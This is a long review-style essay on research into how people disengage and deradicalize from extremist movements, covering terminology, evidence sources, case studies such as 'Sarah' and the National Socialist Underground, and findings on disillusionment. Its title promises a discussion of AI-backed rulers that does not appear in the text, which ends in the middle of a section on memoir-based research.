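# How people leave extremist movements, and whether the same pressures would reach a ruler whose power rests on AI

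## What leaving an extremist movement means and how it is studied

Most people who join a violent or extremist group leave it at some point, and many leave without giving up its beliefs. Terrorism researchers, criminologists and social psychologists study these departures, though for a long time they put far more effort into asking why people join. They distinguish between several things that people usually just call "getting out", and the case of one American woman illustrates the difference.

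"Sarah", a pseudonym the researchers gave her, fell in with skinheads at high school. When the group split into neo-Nazis and anti-racists, she joined the neo-Nazis. Jarrett writes in *One woman’s deradicalisation* (2016) that she had doubts very early, partly because she was breaking the movement's rules herself by seeing a Hispanic man. The Oklahoma City bombing, carried out by a right-wing extremist in 1995, made the doubts worse. She used drink and drugs to suppress them, and whenever she felt her commitment weakening, she recruited more people and started more fights, according to BloombergQuint's *This Woman Turned Away From Violent Right-Wing Extremism*.

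Then her boyfriend robbed a shop and beat the owner while she kept lookout and drove the car. Prison abruptly ended her life in the movement, which she had not chosen to leave. Her social world changed more gradually, as Black women inside befriended her despite her swastika tattoos and she began teaching other prisoners to read. Her beliefs took longest to change, and after her release she was still catching racist thoughts and arguing with them, which she compared to breaking a bad habit. Horgan, Altier and colleagues, who interviewed her, conclude that people can give up an ideology after they leave a movement, even when they were disillusioned before leaving. A single case cannot show how common that order is.

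### The terms

Disengagement means ceasing to take part in a group's violence or activities, whatever the person still believes. Deradicalization means giving up the extremist ideology or its justification of violence. Sarah disengaged when she went to prison, but she was still deradicalizing after her release.

Disengagement and deradicalization can each happen without the other. Windisch, Simi and colleagues, in *Disengagement from Ideologically-Based and Violent Organizations*, describe far-right members who stop going to meetings and marches but still condemn "race-mixing", and members who keep turning up after losing faith in the cause. Horgan (2008), in *Deradicalization or Disengagement*, reported that almost all the former members he interviewed, from more than a dozen radical movements, had disengaged, but he would not call any of them deradicalized. Disengagement also comes in degrees.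 Horgan counts a change of job within the movement as a kind of physical disengagement, so a fighter who marries, gives up operations and starts storing weapons or putting up election posters has partly disengaged while remaining a member.

Criminologists call stopping crime desistance. Sarah desisted when she stopped taking part in robberies, but she only disengaged when she stopped recruiting, because recruiting is legal in the United States. Terrorism researchers have been slow to adopt the term. Griffith University's *When does someone radicalise and deradicalise* (2020) gives two reasons: terrorists typically stop for different reasons than other offenders, and many terrorism researchers trained in political science, where criminological concepts are less familiar.

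Reintegration means building an ordinary life after leaving the movement, with work, relationships and some standing among people who know about the past. A former fighter who has a job and neighbours who greet him has reintegrated, while one who lives alone and avoids everyone, including his old comrades, has only disengaged.

Some people who leave later return to extremist activity, which is called reengagement whether or not anyone detects it. Several of Horgan's interviewees had done this, some in their old role and others in a new one. Recidivism is a narrower term for a new recorded offence, usually a reconviction, after an earlier one. If a man released from a terrorism sentence is convicted of shoplifting, that is general recidivism, while a conviction for plotting an attack is specific recidivism. If he rejoins his old cell and the police never find out, he has reengaged but does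 not appear in recidivism figures.

Researchers do not use consistent terms for leaving an extremist movement. Windisch and colleagues found that "disengagement" was the main term in 22 of the studies they reviewed, "disaffiliation" in 15, "desistance" in 11 and "deconversion" in 9, often for much the same thing. A radical preacher in northern Lebanon objected to the vocabulary on political grounds. He told Horgan that if nothing is wrong with being radical, talk of "deradicalizing" people is offensive. He preferred "reforming".

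### Who decides that a member leaves

Horgan separates voluntary exit from involuntary exit, and individual exit from collective exit. A member who decides that her children matter more than the group leaves voluntarily and alone. Sarah also left alone, but involuntarily, because the police made the decision. The same is true of a member whom the leaders expel for misusing money or weapons, except that the leaders decide. In collective disengagement, a whole group gives up violence, usually because its leaders have decided to, as when the Provisional IRA ordered its units to dump their arms in 2005. This kind of exit may be voluntary for the leaders and involuntary for a volunteer who would rather have fought on.

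The distinction matters when researchers look for motives, because a member whose group has dissolved may have had no reason of his own to stop. A researcher who counts him among people who chose to leave will be trying to explain a choice he didn't make. For this reason, a study of 87 terrorist autobiographies, which Peace Science Digest summarises, sorts exits by whether they were individual and whether they were voluntary, and concentrates on those that were both.

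### Push and pull

Most research on voluntary exit divides its causes into push factors, which are experiences inside the movement that drive a member away, and pull factors, which are things outside it that attract a member to another life. *Turning away from terrorism*, by Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, collects the factors that earlier studies had proposed. The push factors include unmet expectations (for example, a recruit joined to plant bombs but spends his days as a lookout), disillusionment with the group's strategy or its people, the strain of living in secret, inability to cope with violence, loss of faith in the ideology, and burnout. The pull factors include a job or a place to study, the wish to marry, friendships with moderates, money, and amnesty.

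Pushes and pulls work together. Windisch and colleagues expect that an offer of steady work would do much less to draw away a member who has no complaint against the group. Altier and colleagues cite research on ETA, the Basque separatist organisation, which similarly found that amnesty helped members who were already thinking of leaving but did little to make others consider it.

The scheme has weaknesses, which Altier and colleagues acknowledge. It lists reasons for leaving but doesn't explain why the same reason leads one member to leave and not another, or how several reasons combine. It also has no obvious place for whatever keeps a dissatisfied member in the group. Sarah had strong pushes for years, but by her own account she stayed because she lacked the resources to leave and because the group gave her protection and a sense of worth. Anything that keeps in a member who would otherwise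 leave, such as threats, debts, stigma or a lack of friends outside the group, is an exit barrier, and an explanation of leaving needs to cover barriers as much as motives.

Prison is also hard to classify. Windisch and colleagues class it as a push factor because it is a bad consequence of membership. But much of its effect on Sarah came from separating her from her boyfriend and the group, and putting her among people she would otherwise never have spoken to.

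### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot draw a random sample of former terrorists, and they have paid too little attention to the problems this causes. Freilich and LaFree (2016), in *Measurement Issues in the Study of Terrorism*, complain that the few terrorism studies that analyse data tend to focus on their findings and neglect measurement. Most of the evidence comes from four sources, each skewed in a different way.

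Autobiographies cover a whole life, including the years before joining, and describe the inside of organisations that outsiders never see. *In Their Own Words* (Altier, Horgan and Thoroughgood, 2012) recommends them for these reasons while acknowledging their shortcomings. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that scholars have long distrusted them as justifications after the fact or as a way for people with poor career prospects to make money. Leaders and well-educated members are also more likely to write books than drivers and lookouts are, and the form of a book about leaving favours a turning point, whether or not the writer's life had one.

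Interviews let researchers ask former members about things their memoirs leave out, but former members are hard to find. For *Addicted to Hate*, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists for four to eight hours or more each, producing 10,882 pages of transcript. No list of such people exists. Many hide their past because they fear old comrades, prosecutors or employers, and most have cut every tie that might lead a researcher to them. The team therefore used snowball sampling, in which each contact suggests others, from many separate starting points. They state that the resulting sample is not representative. The interviewees' accounts may also be inaccurate, because people partly rebuild an event each time they recall it.

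The two interview projects show how much the choice of interviewees matters. None of Horgan's interviewees had given up their beliefs, but all 89 of Simi's had, because Simi's team was looking for people who regarded themselves as "formers". Neither figure can be used to estimate what share of all leavers keep the ideology.

Offender databases are larger, covering hundreds of people, which makes statistical comparison possible. Researchers build them by coding press reports, court papers and other open sources. But people enter these databases by attracting attention, usually through violence or arrest, so a member who drifted away after a year of meetings is missing. The entries also contain little of the detail that exit research most needs. If no newspaper mentioned that a man had married, the coder cannot tell whether he was single or his marriage went unreported.

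Court and police records are good sources for dates and offences but poor ones for motives, because the people giving statements have something to gain. Defendants, for example, benefit from sounding remorseful. Italy offered members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, shorter sentences or amnesty for testifying against their comrades, and Horgan notes that false testimony and the conviction of innocent people followed. Conviction records also show only the returns to extremism that the authorities detected and proved.

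### Why leavers alone cannot explain leaving

Suppose researchers interview 100 people who left a movement and 80 of them say they had become disillusioned. To tell whether disillusionment makes people leave, the researchers would also need to know how common it is among people who stayed.

Interviews with people who left a movement cannot show on their own whether disillusionment made members more likely to leave. For example, 80 of 100 leavers might say they were disillusioned. If 80 of 100 members who stayed were disillusioned too, then half of the disillusioned members left and so did half of the contented ones, so disillusionment made no difference. If only 20 of the 100 who stayed were disillusioned, then 80% of disillusioned members left, compared with 20% of contented ones, and disillusionment looks very important.

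This is a real possibility, as Sarah's years of unhappy membership suggest. Complaints are common in clandestine groups, and former members have good reason to remember theirs as the start of their leaving. Researchers therefore need to compare leavers with members who stayed, as some research on cults does. Windisch and colleagues report that members close to relatives outside the movement were more likely to leave than members whose family ties were distant, a difference that interviews with leavers alone could not have established.

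Most studies include no members who stayed, and even comparing those who left with those who stayed does not prove a cause. People who keep close to their families may have been less committed from the day they joined, and that weak commitment could explain both the family ties and the leaving. Following the same members over several years would help to establish the order of events, but Altier and colleagues observe that it is very hard to measure members of secret groups repeatedly.

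### What two reviews of the research found

In 2016, Windisch and colleagues published the broader of two systematic reviews. They found 114 original, peer-reviewed studies of why people leave, dating from 1970 to 2015. Only 36 concerned terrorism, and 35 of those appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The rest covered mainstream churches, cults and social movements, and street gangs, which the team included to see which reasons for leaving recur across very different groups. Interviews were used in 78 of the studies. Fifteen studies omitted the number of people examined, and 29 omitted how those people were found.

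The table gives the share of studies in each field that named a factor. A dash means that the review reports no figure.

| Factor | Terrorism (36 studies) | Cults and social movements (25) | Mainstream religion (30) | Street gangs (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disillusionment | 58% | 68% | 57% | 22% |
| Social relationships | 55% | 28% | – | – |
| Violence | 53% | – | – | 39% |
| Imprisonment | 25% | – | – | 4% |
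| Family | – | 24% | 50% | 78% |
| Employment | 11% | – | – | 30% |
| Growing up | – | – | 30% | 17% |

Disillusionment ranks first in every column except the one for gangs, whose members have no ideology to become disillusioned with and leave mainly for their families. "Violence" in the terrorism column mostly means disapproval of violence (14 studies) rather than having been a victim of it (5). The dash for family in the same column is misleading, because the review defines social relationships as friends, co-workers and neighbours but reports under that heading that the strongest motive for leaving militant racist youth groups was to start a family.

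These percentages show how many studies mention a factor, not how many people leave because of it. Disillusionment, for example, appears in 58 per cent of terrorism studies. A factor that researchers routinely ask about will score higher than one they forget to ask about. The review also gave every study equal weight, although sample sizes ranged from one person to 48,499.

The second review, *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* (2021), starts roughly where the first stops. Morrison, Silke and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the British security agencies and Home Office partly fund. They screened more than 83,000 documents and kept 95 reports, but fully analysed only the 29 that passed a quality check.

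The CREST review draws eleven themes from the 29: opportunity, disillusionment, trust, family and friends, prison, identity, exit programmes, the use of former extremists as helpers, physical security, mental health and reintegration. CREST gives no count for most of these, so the themes cannot be ranked against the table above. The review describes people who leave as "invariably" disillusioned with something, whether the personnel, the strategy or the daily routine. It adds that disillusionment may not lead to exit unless the person also sees a safe and lasting way out. Prison comes up repeatedly as a setting for exit, because it separates members from the group, gives them time to think and gives them access to programmes.

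In a later synopsis, CREST arranged the themes into a model that partly fixes the push and pull scheme. Disillusionment, mental strain, prison, family and outside helpers can all start a change. Whether the member then leaves depends on whether they trust whoever is offering help, have a credible opportunity to leave, and can leave safely. The evidence is still mostly interviews, memoirs and case studies. Comparison groups are generally lacking, though CREST singles out one of the 29 studies that passed the quality check as a notable exception.

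## Changing behaviour and changing belief

Many of the reasons for leaving in these reviews, such as a new family or a prison sentence, can end a person's activity without changing what they believe. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think that exit programmes, which are organised to help people leave extremism or stay out of it, have done enough when a person stops taking part. Others expect someone who still believes to go back eventually.

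### Four combinations

A person can be active or inactive, and can believe or not, which gives four combinations. Real people fit each of them.

| | Holds the ideology | Does not hold the ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Uwe Mundlos, the ideologue of a German neo-Nazi terror cell | Far-right members who keep turning up after losing faith; Beate Zschäpe as a teenager in a left-wing gang; Diego José Frías Álvarez, a neo-Nazi who helped jihadists |
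| Inactive | Steven Smyrek, a would-be suicide bomber, after his release; some Colombian fighters whose commanders demobilised them | "Jackson", a former white supremacist who became a civil rights activist |

Mundlos and Zschäpe belonged to the National Socialist Underground, a cell that murdered ten people in Germany before the police discovered it by chance in 2011. *From Traitor to Zealot*, Koehler's book about extremists who change sides, describes Mundlos as the member who set out to educate and harden the others. At about 14, Zschäpe had joined a left-wing punk gang in the East German city of Jena, where she had a boyfriend, and she helped plan and carry out an attack on a youth club known for its neo-Nazi skinheads. Koehler doubts that she was ever a convinced leftist. She seems to have wanted friends and excitement, and within about three years she had moved to the neo-Nazi scene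 with Mundlos.

Frías Álvarez worked for a cause he never adopted. Catalan police arrested him in 2015 on suspicion of supplying a jihadist cell with weapons and suggesting targets around Barcelona. He had been a candidate for a far-right party with anti-Muslim allies, and he did not convert to Islam. In *Fringe Fluidity*, Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman attribute his involvement to the hatred of Jews he shared with the cell.

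Members who have lost faith may stay for their friends or out of fear. Sarah was nearly in this position during her years of doubt.

Smyrek, a German convert to Islam, went to Israel in 1997 to carry out a suicide attack for the Lebanese group Hizballah and was arrested there. Israel freed him in a prisoner exchange in 2004 after he signed a document that reportedly renounced violence. Back in Europe, he told a filmmaker that it was an honour to die for Islam and that "when the order comes you have to carry it out". Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report no later plot, but he seems to have been inactive only because no order came.

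*Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) compared schemes for former militants in five countries. It found that whole units in Colombia had demobilised because their commanders put the fighters' names on a list, so the fighters had less say in whether to leave. Some went home still loyal to the group's aims.

### Cases that test the definitions

Someone who renounces violence but keeps the movement's goal has disengaged, though it is less clear whether he has deradicalized. Northern Ireland produced many such people. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the authorities released paramilitary prisoners early if their organisations kept to a ceasefire, without asking them to change their beliefs.

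A former republican prisoner who now campaigns peacefully for a united Ireland counts as deradicalized if he has concluded that killing people for Irish unity was wrong, because he has then given up the ideology's justification of violence. He does not count as deradicalized if he thinks the killing was right at the time but has stopped being useful. He would vote and march the same way in either case, so an observer could tell which view he held only if violence began to look useful again.

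It also matters whether the goal can be achieved peacefully. Legal parties seek Irish unity through elections, so a person can coherently want a united Ireland and reject force. A white supremacist who renounces violence but still wants to expel every non-white person from the United States has kept an aim that nobody could achieve peacefully.

A militant may also renounce violence in only one country. In Yemen, the judge Hamoud al-Hitar ran a programme of religious debate with imprisoned militants. He never made clear whether he counted graduates who went to fight in Iraq as failures. A graduate could sincerely reject violence at home and still think it a duty abroad.

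Horgan and Braddock define deradicalization partly by its result, as a reduction in commitment that leaves a person no longer at risk of engaging in violence. Both republicans would qualify under this definition, provided neither fights again. But if deradicalization lowers the risk by definition, nobody can test whether changing people's beliefs makes them less likely to be violent. Researchers could test this if the definition referred only to belief.

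People who switch to an opposed extremist ideology pose a different problem. David Myatt helped found the British National Socialist Movement and wrote a handbook on "Aryan revolution". In 1998 he converted to Islam, then praised Osama bin Laden and urged all enemies of "the Zionists" to join the jihad. A researcher who followed only the far right would have recorded him as a leader who had left and renounced the cause. Deradicalization therefore has to mean giving up all extremist ideology, including any that replaces the original. Myatt did that later, when he rejected both Islam and extremism for a philosophy of his own.

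His explanation for the switch suggests that his beliefs had changed less than it seemed. He no longer believed that nationalists in any Western country could carry out a successful uprising, but he still had the same enemy. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman studied eight people who had moved between neo-Nazism and militant Islamism or worked for both, and found that hatred of Jews linked the two causes for several of them.

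Switching between kinds of extremism seems to go mostly in one direction. In the chapter *Who Are Extremist Side-Switchers and What Drives Them?* (2021), Koehler reports almost nobody who had left an Islamist extremist group for another kind of extremism. Both projects looked for people who had switched, so neither can show how common switching is among people who leave.

In an article for the University of Oslo, researchers describe side-switching as failed deradicalization. People who switch and people who moderate both begin by becoming disillusioned. The researchers suggest that switchers keep an extremist way of thinking, seeing everything in black and white and dismissing contrary evidence, so they look for another doctrine that suits it. Their example is Devon Arthurs, an 18-year-old who had moved from the far right to radical Islamism and in 2017 killed two room-mates for mocking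 his conversion. The researchers recommend that programmes work on how people think as well as what they think, for instance by asking someone how he decides which news to trust.

This is a hypothesis, and the researchers do not compare how the two groups think. It also fits Zschäpe badly, because she changed sides when she got a new boyfriend and had little doctrine to replace.

### The argument for targeting behaviour

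Horgan and Braddock called the preoccupation with deradicalization "premature and naïve". They proposed to rename the programmes "risk reduction" initiatives, since preventing a return to terrorism was the one aim that all of them shared. With a point about liberty that others have added, the argument for making behaviour the target has four premises:

1. Most people who leave are not driven out by a change of belief.
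2. People who keep their beliefs can stay out of violence.
3. Nobody can reliably measure whether a person's beliefs have changed.
4. A liberal state should not police what people think.

Horgan's 2008 interviews support the claim about why people leave, and he would not call any of the interviewees deradicalized. Many members also joined for reasons that had little to do with doctrine. In *Motivational dynamics of German Salafist jihadists*, Moeller, Langer and Scheithauer (2022) analysed long interviews with three men who had joined or supported jihadist groups abroad, and the themes they identified included belonging, significance and excitement.

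Three men are too few to show much about jihadists in general, but they illustrate what Holbrook (2025) calls the "true-believer" fallacy, which is to assume that someone who shows signs of an ideology has absorbed a strict doctrine with definite goals. Holbrook still thinks that ideology matters. But a programme that aims to refute a doctrine has little to offer a man who joined for companionship. This premise is limited because it concerns only why people leave, and what gets someone out may not be enough to keep him out.

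The best evidence that people can stay peaceful while keeping their beliefs comes from Northern Ireland. Horgan and Braddock cite a count in which 16 of 450 prisoners released early had gone back to prison for terrorism-related activity. These men had unusually strong reasons not to reoffend. Their leaders wanted the ceasefire to hold, and a man who broke the terms of his release had to serve the rest of his old sentence on top of any new one. The count doesn't show what the same men would have done if their leaders had called them back to war.

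Belief is hard to measure mainly because prisoners can gain so much by faking a change. Yemen freed militants who renounced violence after weeks of debate and helped them find work. Horgan and Braddock ask how anyone could tell a man who had changed from one who only wanted to go home. Al-Hitar claimed to have persuaded 98 per cent of the prisoners influenced by al-Qaeda, but two or three of the men who attacked the American embassy in Yemen in 2008 had allegedly been through his programme. In Saudi Arabia, many prisoners recanted after a single session, but the staff kept them in counselling.

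Britain had a similar experience with Usman Khan, who killed two people near London Bridge in 2019. According to UnHerd (2021), he was taking part in the government's Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which includes theological and ideological mentoring.

Behaviour is easier to observe than belief, which is a reason to rely more on what people do than on what they say they believe. Behaviour is still an incomplete measure, because the police miss some returns to extremism.

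The objection from liberty would apply even if there were a perfect test of belief. People in liberal states are free to hold repugnant opinions, and a state that releases only prisoners who recant is punishing the others for what they think. Such a policy also gives every prisoner a reason to lie, which makes belief even harder to measure. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, sees the country's move towards disengagement as an admission that "seeking to change a person's beliefs is a perilous endeavour".

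This objection applies to compulsion and has much less force against a mentor who argues with a willing prisoner. But the Oslo researchers warn that even this kind of mentoring risks "reverse brainwashing", in which the people running a programme replace an extreme belief with a moderate one they have chosen, leaving the person no better at thinking for himself.

Together the four premises make a strong case that conduct should decide when a prisoner goes free or supervision ends, but a much weaker case that programmes should leave belief alone. Horgan and Braddock thought it "highly questionable" whether people had to deradicalize because they lacked convincing data.

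### The reply that such exits are fragile

Speckhard and Ellenberg, in *The Disengagement and Deradicalization Debate*, argue that real rehabilitation requires a change in both behaviour and belief. They were writing about the Islamic State fighters and families whom Kurdish-led forces were holding in north-east Syria. Those people had stopped fighting because they had lost and were detained, so their good behaviour gave little indication of what they would do once free.

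The reply is that a person who stops for an outside reason has stopped only for as long as that reason lasts. Prison sentences end, marriages fail and leaders change their minds. He still thinks the fight is right, so he needs only an opportunity to return to it, while someone who has given up the belief would have to be persuaded again. Smyrek's remark about waiting for the order is a clear example.

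A second premise is that believers can serve a movement without taking part in violence, by recruiting, raising money or bringing up their children in it. Horgan and Braddock allow for this by listing giving up terrorist operations and giving up radical politics as separate things a programme might ask for. An official who judged a programme only by whether participants committed violence would count a full-time recruiter as a success.

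The conclusion that exits last longer when belief also changes doesn't follow from the premises alone, because the outside reasons for leaving may last a lifetime. A man who leaves at 30 to raise a family may be too settled at 50 to go back, whatever he believes. To test it, researchers would have to compare leavers who have similar jobs, families and supervision but different beliefs, and see who returns.

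Exits can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. Horgan and Braddock cite a finding that nearly 17 per cent of the gang members Colombian authorities captured in 2006 and 2007 were demobilised fighters. Because criminal gangs don't offer a political cause, many of these men probably joined for an income, which changing their political beliefs would not have provided.

Horgan's position has softened since 2010. *Does Deradicalization Work?* (Horgan, Meredith and Papatheodorou, 2020) argues that deradicalization programmes can be effective, "but just not for everyone", and that governments should keep funding them. In a talk published by the Henry Jackson Society, Horgan complained that policy papers treat disengagement and deradicalization as substitutes, when they are distinct and only sometimes related.

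The two sides are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests, because a government can require people to stop taking part and offer help with changing their beliefs to those who want it. The remaining dispute is over how much of a limited budget to spend on changing beliefs. That depends on whether people's beliefs predict who returns to the movement, which can only be learned from records of people who have left.

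### What remains after the belief has gone

A change of belief may be incomplete even after someone has rejected an ideology, though both sides tend to treat it as finished. Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former white supremacists, all of whom had rejected the ideology and left the movement, some more than a decade earlier. Yet 74 described leaving as substantially difficult, and 62 described urges to return to hate or some kind of relapse. Thirty-five explicitly called hate an addiction.

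Simi and colleagues sorted these experiences into two types. In the milder type, an old thought or feeling comes back for a moment, usually because something triggers it. Teddy, a former racist skinhead, gets goose bumps when a swastika appears in a war documentary, even one that shows the Germans losing. Brent, who is married to a Black woman, still enjoys neo-Nazi rock music and says he can't stop listening to it.

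In the other type, the person briefly acts like their old self. Bonnie, who had left recently, got into an argument at a fast-food restaurant about a missing part of her order. She shouted a racial slur at the Mexican woman behind the counter, yelled "white power" and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was ashamed when she talked about it later. Jackson had been out for more than 15 years when he learned that his daughter was seeing a Latino man. He shouted at her about bloodlines until she cried, and it took him about half an hour to realise what he had done.

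Some interviewees had learned to interrupt these reactions by talking to themselves. When another driver cuts him up, Darren, a lorry driver, starts to assume the man is an illegal immigrant, then catches himself. He tells himself that the man may be having a bad day and that "you're not that guy anymore". Simi and colleagues describe this as using slow, deliberate thinking against a fast, emotional habit, and report mixed results.

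The interviews are good evidence that a sincere change of belief can leave old reactions in place. Bonnie and Jackson had no reason to invent stories that made them look bad, and many of the 89 interviewees described something similar, so the reactions aren't peculiar to one or two people. The interviews also show what the reactions feel like and what triggers them, which conviction records can't.

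Simi's team interviewed only people who still considered themselves to have left, which excluded anyone who had given in to the urges and gone back. The interviews therefore can't show how common such reactions are among everyone who leaves, or whether the reactions lead people back. The team also didn't interview people who had left other absorbing ways of life, such as the army or a strict religious order, so the study can't show how much these reactions are specific to leaving hate groups.

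Simi and colleagues suggest that years in the movement may alter the brain in ways that resemble drug addiction, but they did not measure anyone's brain. They call for studies that combine interviews with brain imaging. They also acknowledge that Americans often describe bad behaviour in medical terms, and that calling hate an addiction may relieve a person of some responsibility for it.

### Six people in therapy

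If old reactions outlast the belief, therapy might help with them. *Disengagement and reintegration as psychosocial capacity-building after violent extremism* (Ramaswamy, October 2026) reports on six people who tried it. They came from far-right, Islamist or incel circles (incels are men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships), and all had been out for at least two years. Each had about 17 to 29 online sessions over nine to twelve months. The treatment included EMDR, a trauma therapy in which the patient recalls a distressing memory while following a repeated movement or sound. Ramaswamy interviewed them at intervals and compared what they said.

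The interviewees described becoming better able to bear distress and to talk about their past without being overwhelmed by shame. They also trusted other people's help more and thought less in terms of "us and them". One man from the far right had been unable to speak to left-wingers without losing his temper. By his last interview, he was stopping to chat with members of the Labour and Green parties. He still disagreed with them and expected to continue, because his politics were "not going to be cured by psychology".

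He is almost the reverse of Jackson, whose convictions had changed long before but whose anger could still take over. Belief, in the everyday sense, seems to include both the opinions a person would defend and the reactions they have before thinking, and the two can change at different times. A programme that tested only opinions would have missed most of what changed in this man.

Ramaswamy does not claim that the therapy caused the changes, and the study could not have shown that it did, because it had no comparison group and people who have been out for several years may grow calmer without therapy. The six participants volunteered from a group of ten who were all already engaged in or committed to work against extremism or violence, so they were probably steadier and more reflective than most people who leave extremist movements.

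The most serious problem is that Ramaswamy was both therapist and interviewer, so the six patients had reason to please her and she had reason to hope for progress. She kept her clinical notes out of the analysis and had two colleagues review about a tenth of the interview material. But she concedes that after months of therapy her patients may have learned to describe themselves in its language, and checking the transcripts can't correct for that.

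The study also provides little evidence on whether such changes keep people out of extremist movements. One participant, who was short of money, admitted feeling drawn back to work on the fringes of extremism because it had once paid. This person was looking for a job and for volunteer work that would make some amends, and had found the right much quicker than the left to welcome a newcomer.

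## Disillusionment with the group

Roger (a pseudonym) left an American white-power group without changing his views on race. He was fed up with people who talked about fighting a holy war but could not get a hundred supporters to turn up. The movement had become parties, demonstrations and complaining, and he was "done with the organizations". *Organizational [Dis]trust* (Windisch, Ligon and Simi, 2017) uses his story to show how members become disillusioned.

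Disillusionment is the loss of trust or hope in a group's strategy, leaders, members or daily work. A member can become disillusioned and still believe in the ideology, as Roger did. Disillusionment depends on what the member hoped for, so a meeting where everyone gets drunk will disappoint a recruit who wanted a disciplined army, but not one who came for the company. The 2016 review by Windisch and colleagues found disillusionment in more terrorism studies than any other reason for leaving. This doesn't establish what members become disillusioned with, or whether disillusionment causes them to leave.

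### What members lose faith in

Some members decide that the strategy cannot work, and others object to particular actions. Michael Kenney interviewed former activists of al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist network that preached and demonstrated for an Islamic state. In The Conversation's *Why Anjem Choudary's release from prison won't necessarily reboot al-Muhajiroun*, he writes that some had tired of trying to establish a caliphate in Britain, which had come to seem impossible. Altier and colleagues cite two studies of ETA in which disillusionment with the overall strategy or with specific actions was a key reason for leaving.

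Other al-Muhajiroun activists were fed up with their leader, Anjem Choudary, whom they found dogmatic. Disillusioned members can challenge their leader instead of leaving. According to Cambridge Blog's *On Anjem Choudary's Release from Prison* (2018), activists in Whitechapel, in east London, tried to overthrow him.

Fellow members can be just as disappointing. Rachael, a former white supremacist in the study by Windisch and colleagues, saw that men in her group lived on welfare, took drugs and beat their wives, and she did not want her child near them. Members who joined mainly for companionship may be especially vulnerable to this disappointment because they have little else to stay for. Members also complain about their daily work, like the would-be bomber who spends his time as a lookout.

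Losing faith in the ideology is distinct from becoming disillusioned with the group. Dalgaard-Nielsen's *Promoting Exit* describes militants who no longer believed that violence was liberating, or that dividing the world into "us" and "them" made sense. Extremist ideologies are often partly protected from such doubts because believers can dismiss contrary evidence as part of a conspiracy.

It is not always clear whether someone left over strategy or ideology. Nasir Abbas left Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian jihadist organisation that carried out several deadly attacks in the 2000s, partly because he did not accept that Islam allowed attacks on civilians. The Washington Institute classifies this as an ideological reason, but another researcher could reasonably classify it as a disagreement about tactics. Any figure for how often people leave over ideology therefore depends partly on how researchers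 classify such cases.

### From expectation to departure

The sociologist Helen Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had given up a role central to their identity, including former clergy, spouses, prostitutes and convicts. The process she described, known as role exit, starts with doubt, followed by a search for alternatives, a turning point and life as an "ex". The experience of Ashley, a former environmental extremist interviewed by Windisch and colleagues, follows this sequence quite closely.

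Ashley had known the people in her group for years and expected them to behave like friends. When she became the victim of a violent crime, she asked them for help and they gave her none, while her friends outside politics helped her. Organisational psychologists would call this a breach of the "psychological contract", the unwritten expectations people have of an organisation they join. Windisch and colleagues cite research suggesting that people overgeneralise from vivid events like this one and start to distrust the whole institution. They also cite a study that followed newly hired employees, in which those who had trusted their employer least at the start reacted to a breach with more distrust. This may help explain why the same let-down makes one member leave and not another.

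Ashley began to doubt privately. She concluded that the group cared about her as an organiser and not as a person, and she compared herself to someone in church who mumbles the hymns without believing the words. Ebaugh found that some people spend years at this stage and others never get beyond it. Doubters often show signs of dissatisfaction before they know the cause.

People who get beyond it start to weigh up other lives and sometimes try one out. Ashley started living with her sibling and decided to finish college. Her exit was gradual, but many of Ebaugh's interviewees reached a turning point when an event made it obvious that they could not carry on. They often marked the decision with an outward act such as resigning. People leaving a secret group rarely have anywhere to send a resignation letter, but they can stop answering calls or turning up.

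*Leaving ideological groups behind* describes a similar course, based on interviews with 27 former members of groups ranging from outlaw motorcycle clubs and cults to military special forces. After some trigger, members came to see the group as inconsistent with who they thought they were. They tried to manage that conflict, and eventually decided to leave and moderated their beliefs.

Not everyone goes through all of this. Jared, a former white supremacist, went to a party for the birth of his first child, where a fellow member beat him up. The others called him a traitor for living among Mexicans. He stopped going to the group's events almost immediately. Altier and colleagues find Ebaugh's account useful but have strong reservations about treating it as a fixed sequence of stages. Dalgaard-Nielsen also reports that people can lose faith gradually or through one dramatic experience.

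People who doubt the group can also stay because they have nobody to discuss their doubts with. Chernov Hwang (2016), who studies Indonesian jihadists, argues that talking about disillusionment, especially in prison, can embolden people who are "thinking" about disengaging to go through with it.

### What 87 memoirs show

Interviews like these show how disillusionment works, but not how often it matters. In *Why they leave*, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017) tried to find out by analysing 87 English-language autobiographies written between 1912 and 2011. The autobiographers had been bomb makers, gunmen, propagandists and lookouts in left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious organisations, and a few were still involved.

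The researchers counted periods of involvement instead of people because many of the writers had joined and left more than once. Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations* lists 185 periods of sustained involvement and 170 exits, each followed by a sustained time away. In the other 15 cases, the writer was presumably still involved when they finished writing.

For each exit, the researchers recorded which push and pull factors the writer had experienced beforehand and which ones the writer said had contributed to it. They then compared members who chose to leave with members who had no choice. Prisoners probably make up most of the second group, since Altier and Boyle later counted 82 periods in these data that ended in prison.

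This comparison partly solves the problem of studying only people who left. Members who were arrested did not leave by choice, so they can stand in for those who would have stayed. They are an imperfect substitute because some of them would have left within the year anyway.

Members were more likely to have left by choice if they had become disillusioned with the group's strategy or actions, its leaders, its other members or their own daily activities. Burnout also played some part. The writers cited push factors as a large part of their decision more often than pull factors. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the reasons they cited least.

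Pull factors such as jobs and families had no statistically significant relationship with the decision to leave, though they clearly mattered to some people. With 170 exits, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Pull factors appeared more often in the accounts of members who were less committed to the ideology when they left. This could mean either that weak believers are more easily drawn away or that a new job or marriage weakened their belief.

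Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29 per cent of decisions to leave. But in a newspaper article republished by Almendron, two of the researchers, Altier and Boyle, attribute only 16 per cent of decisions to leave to this loss of faith.

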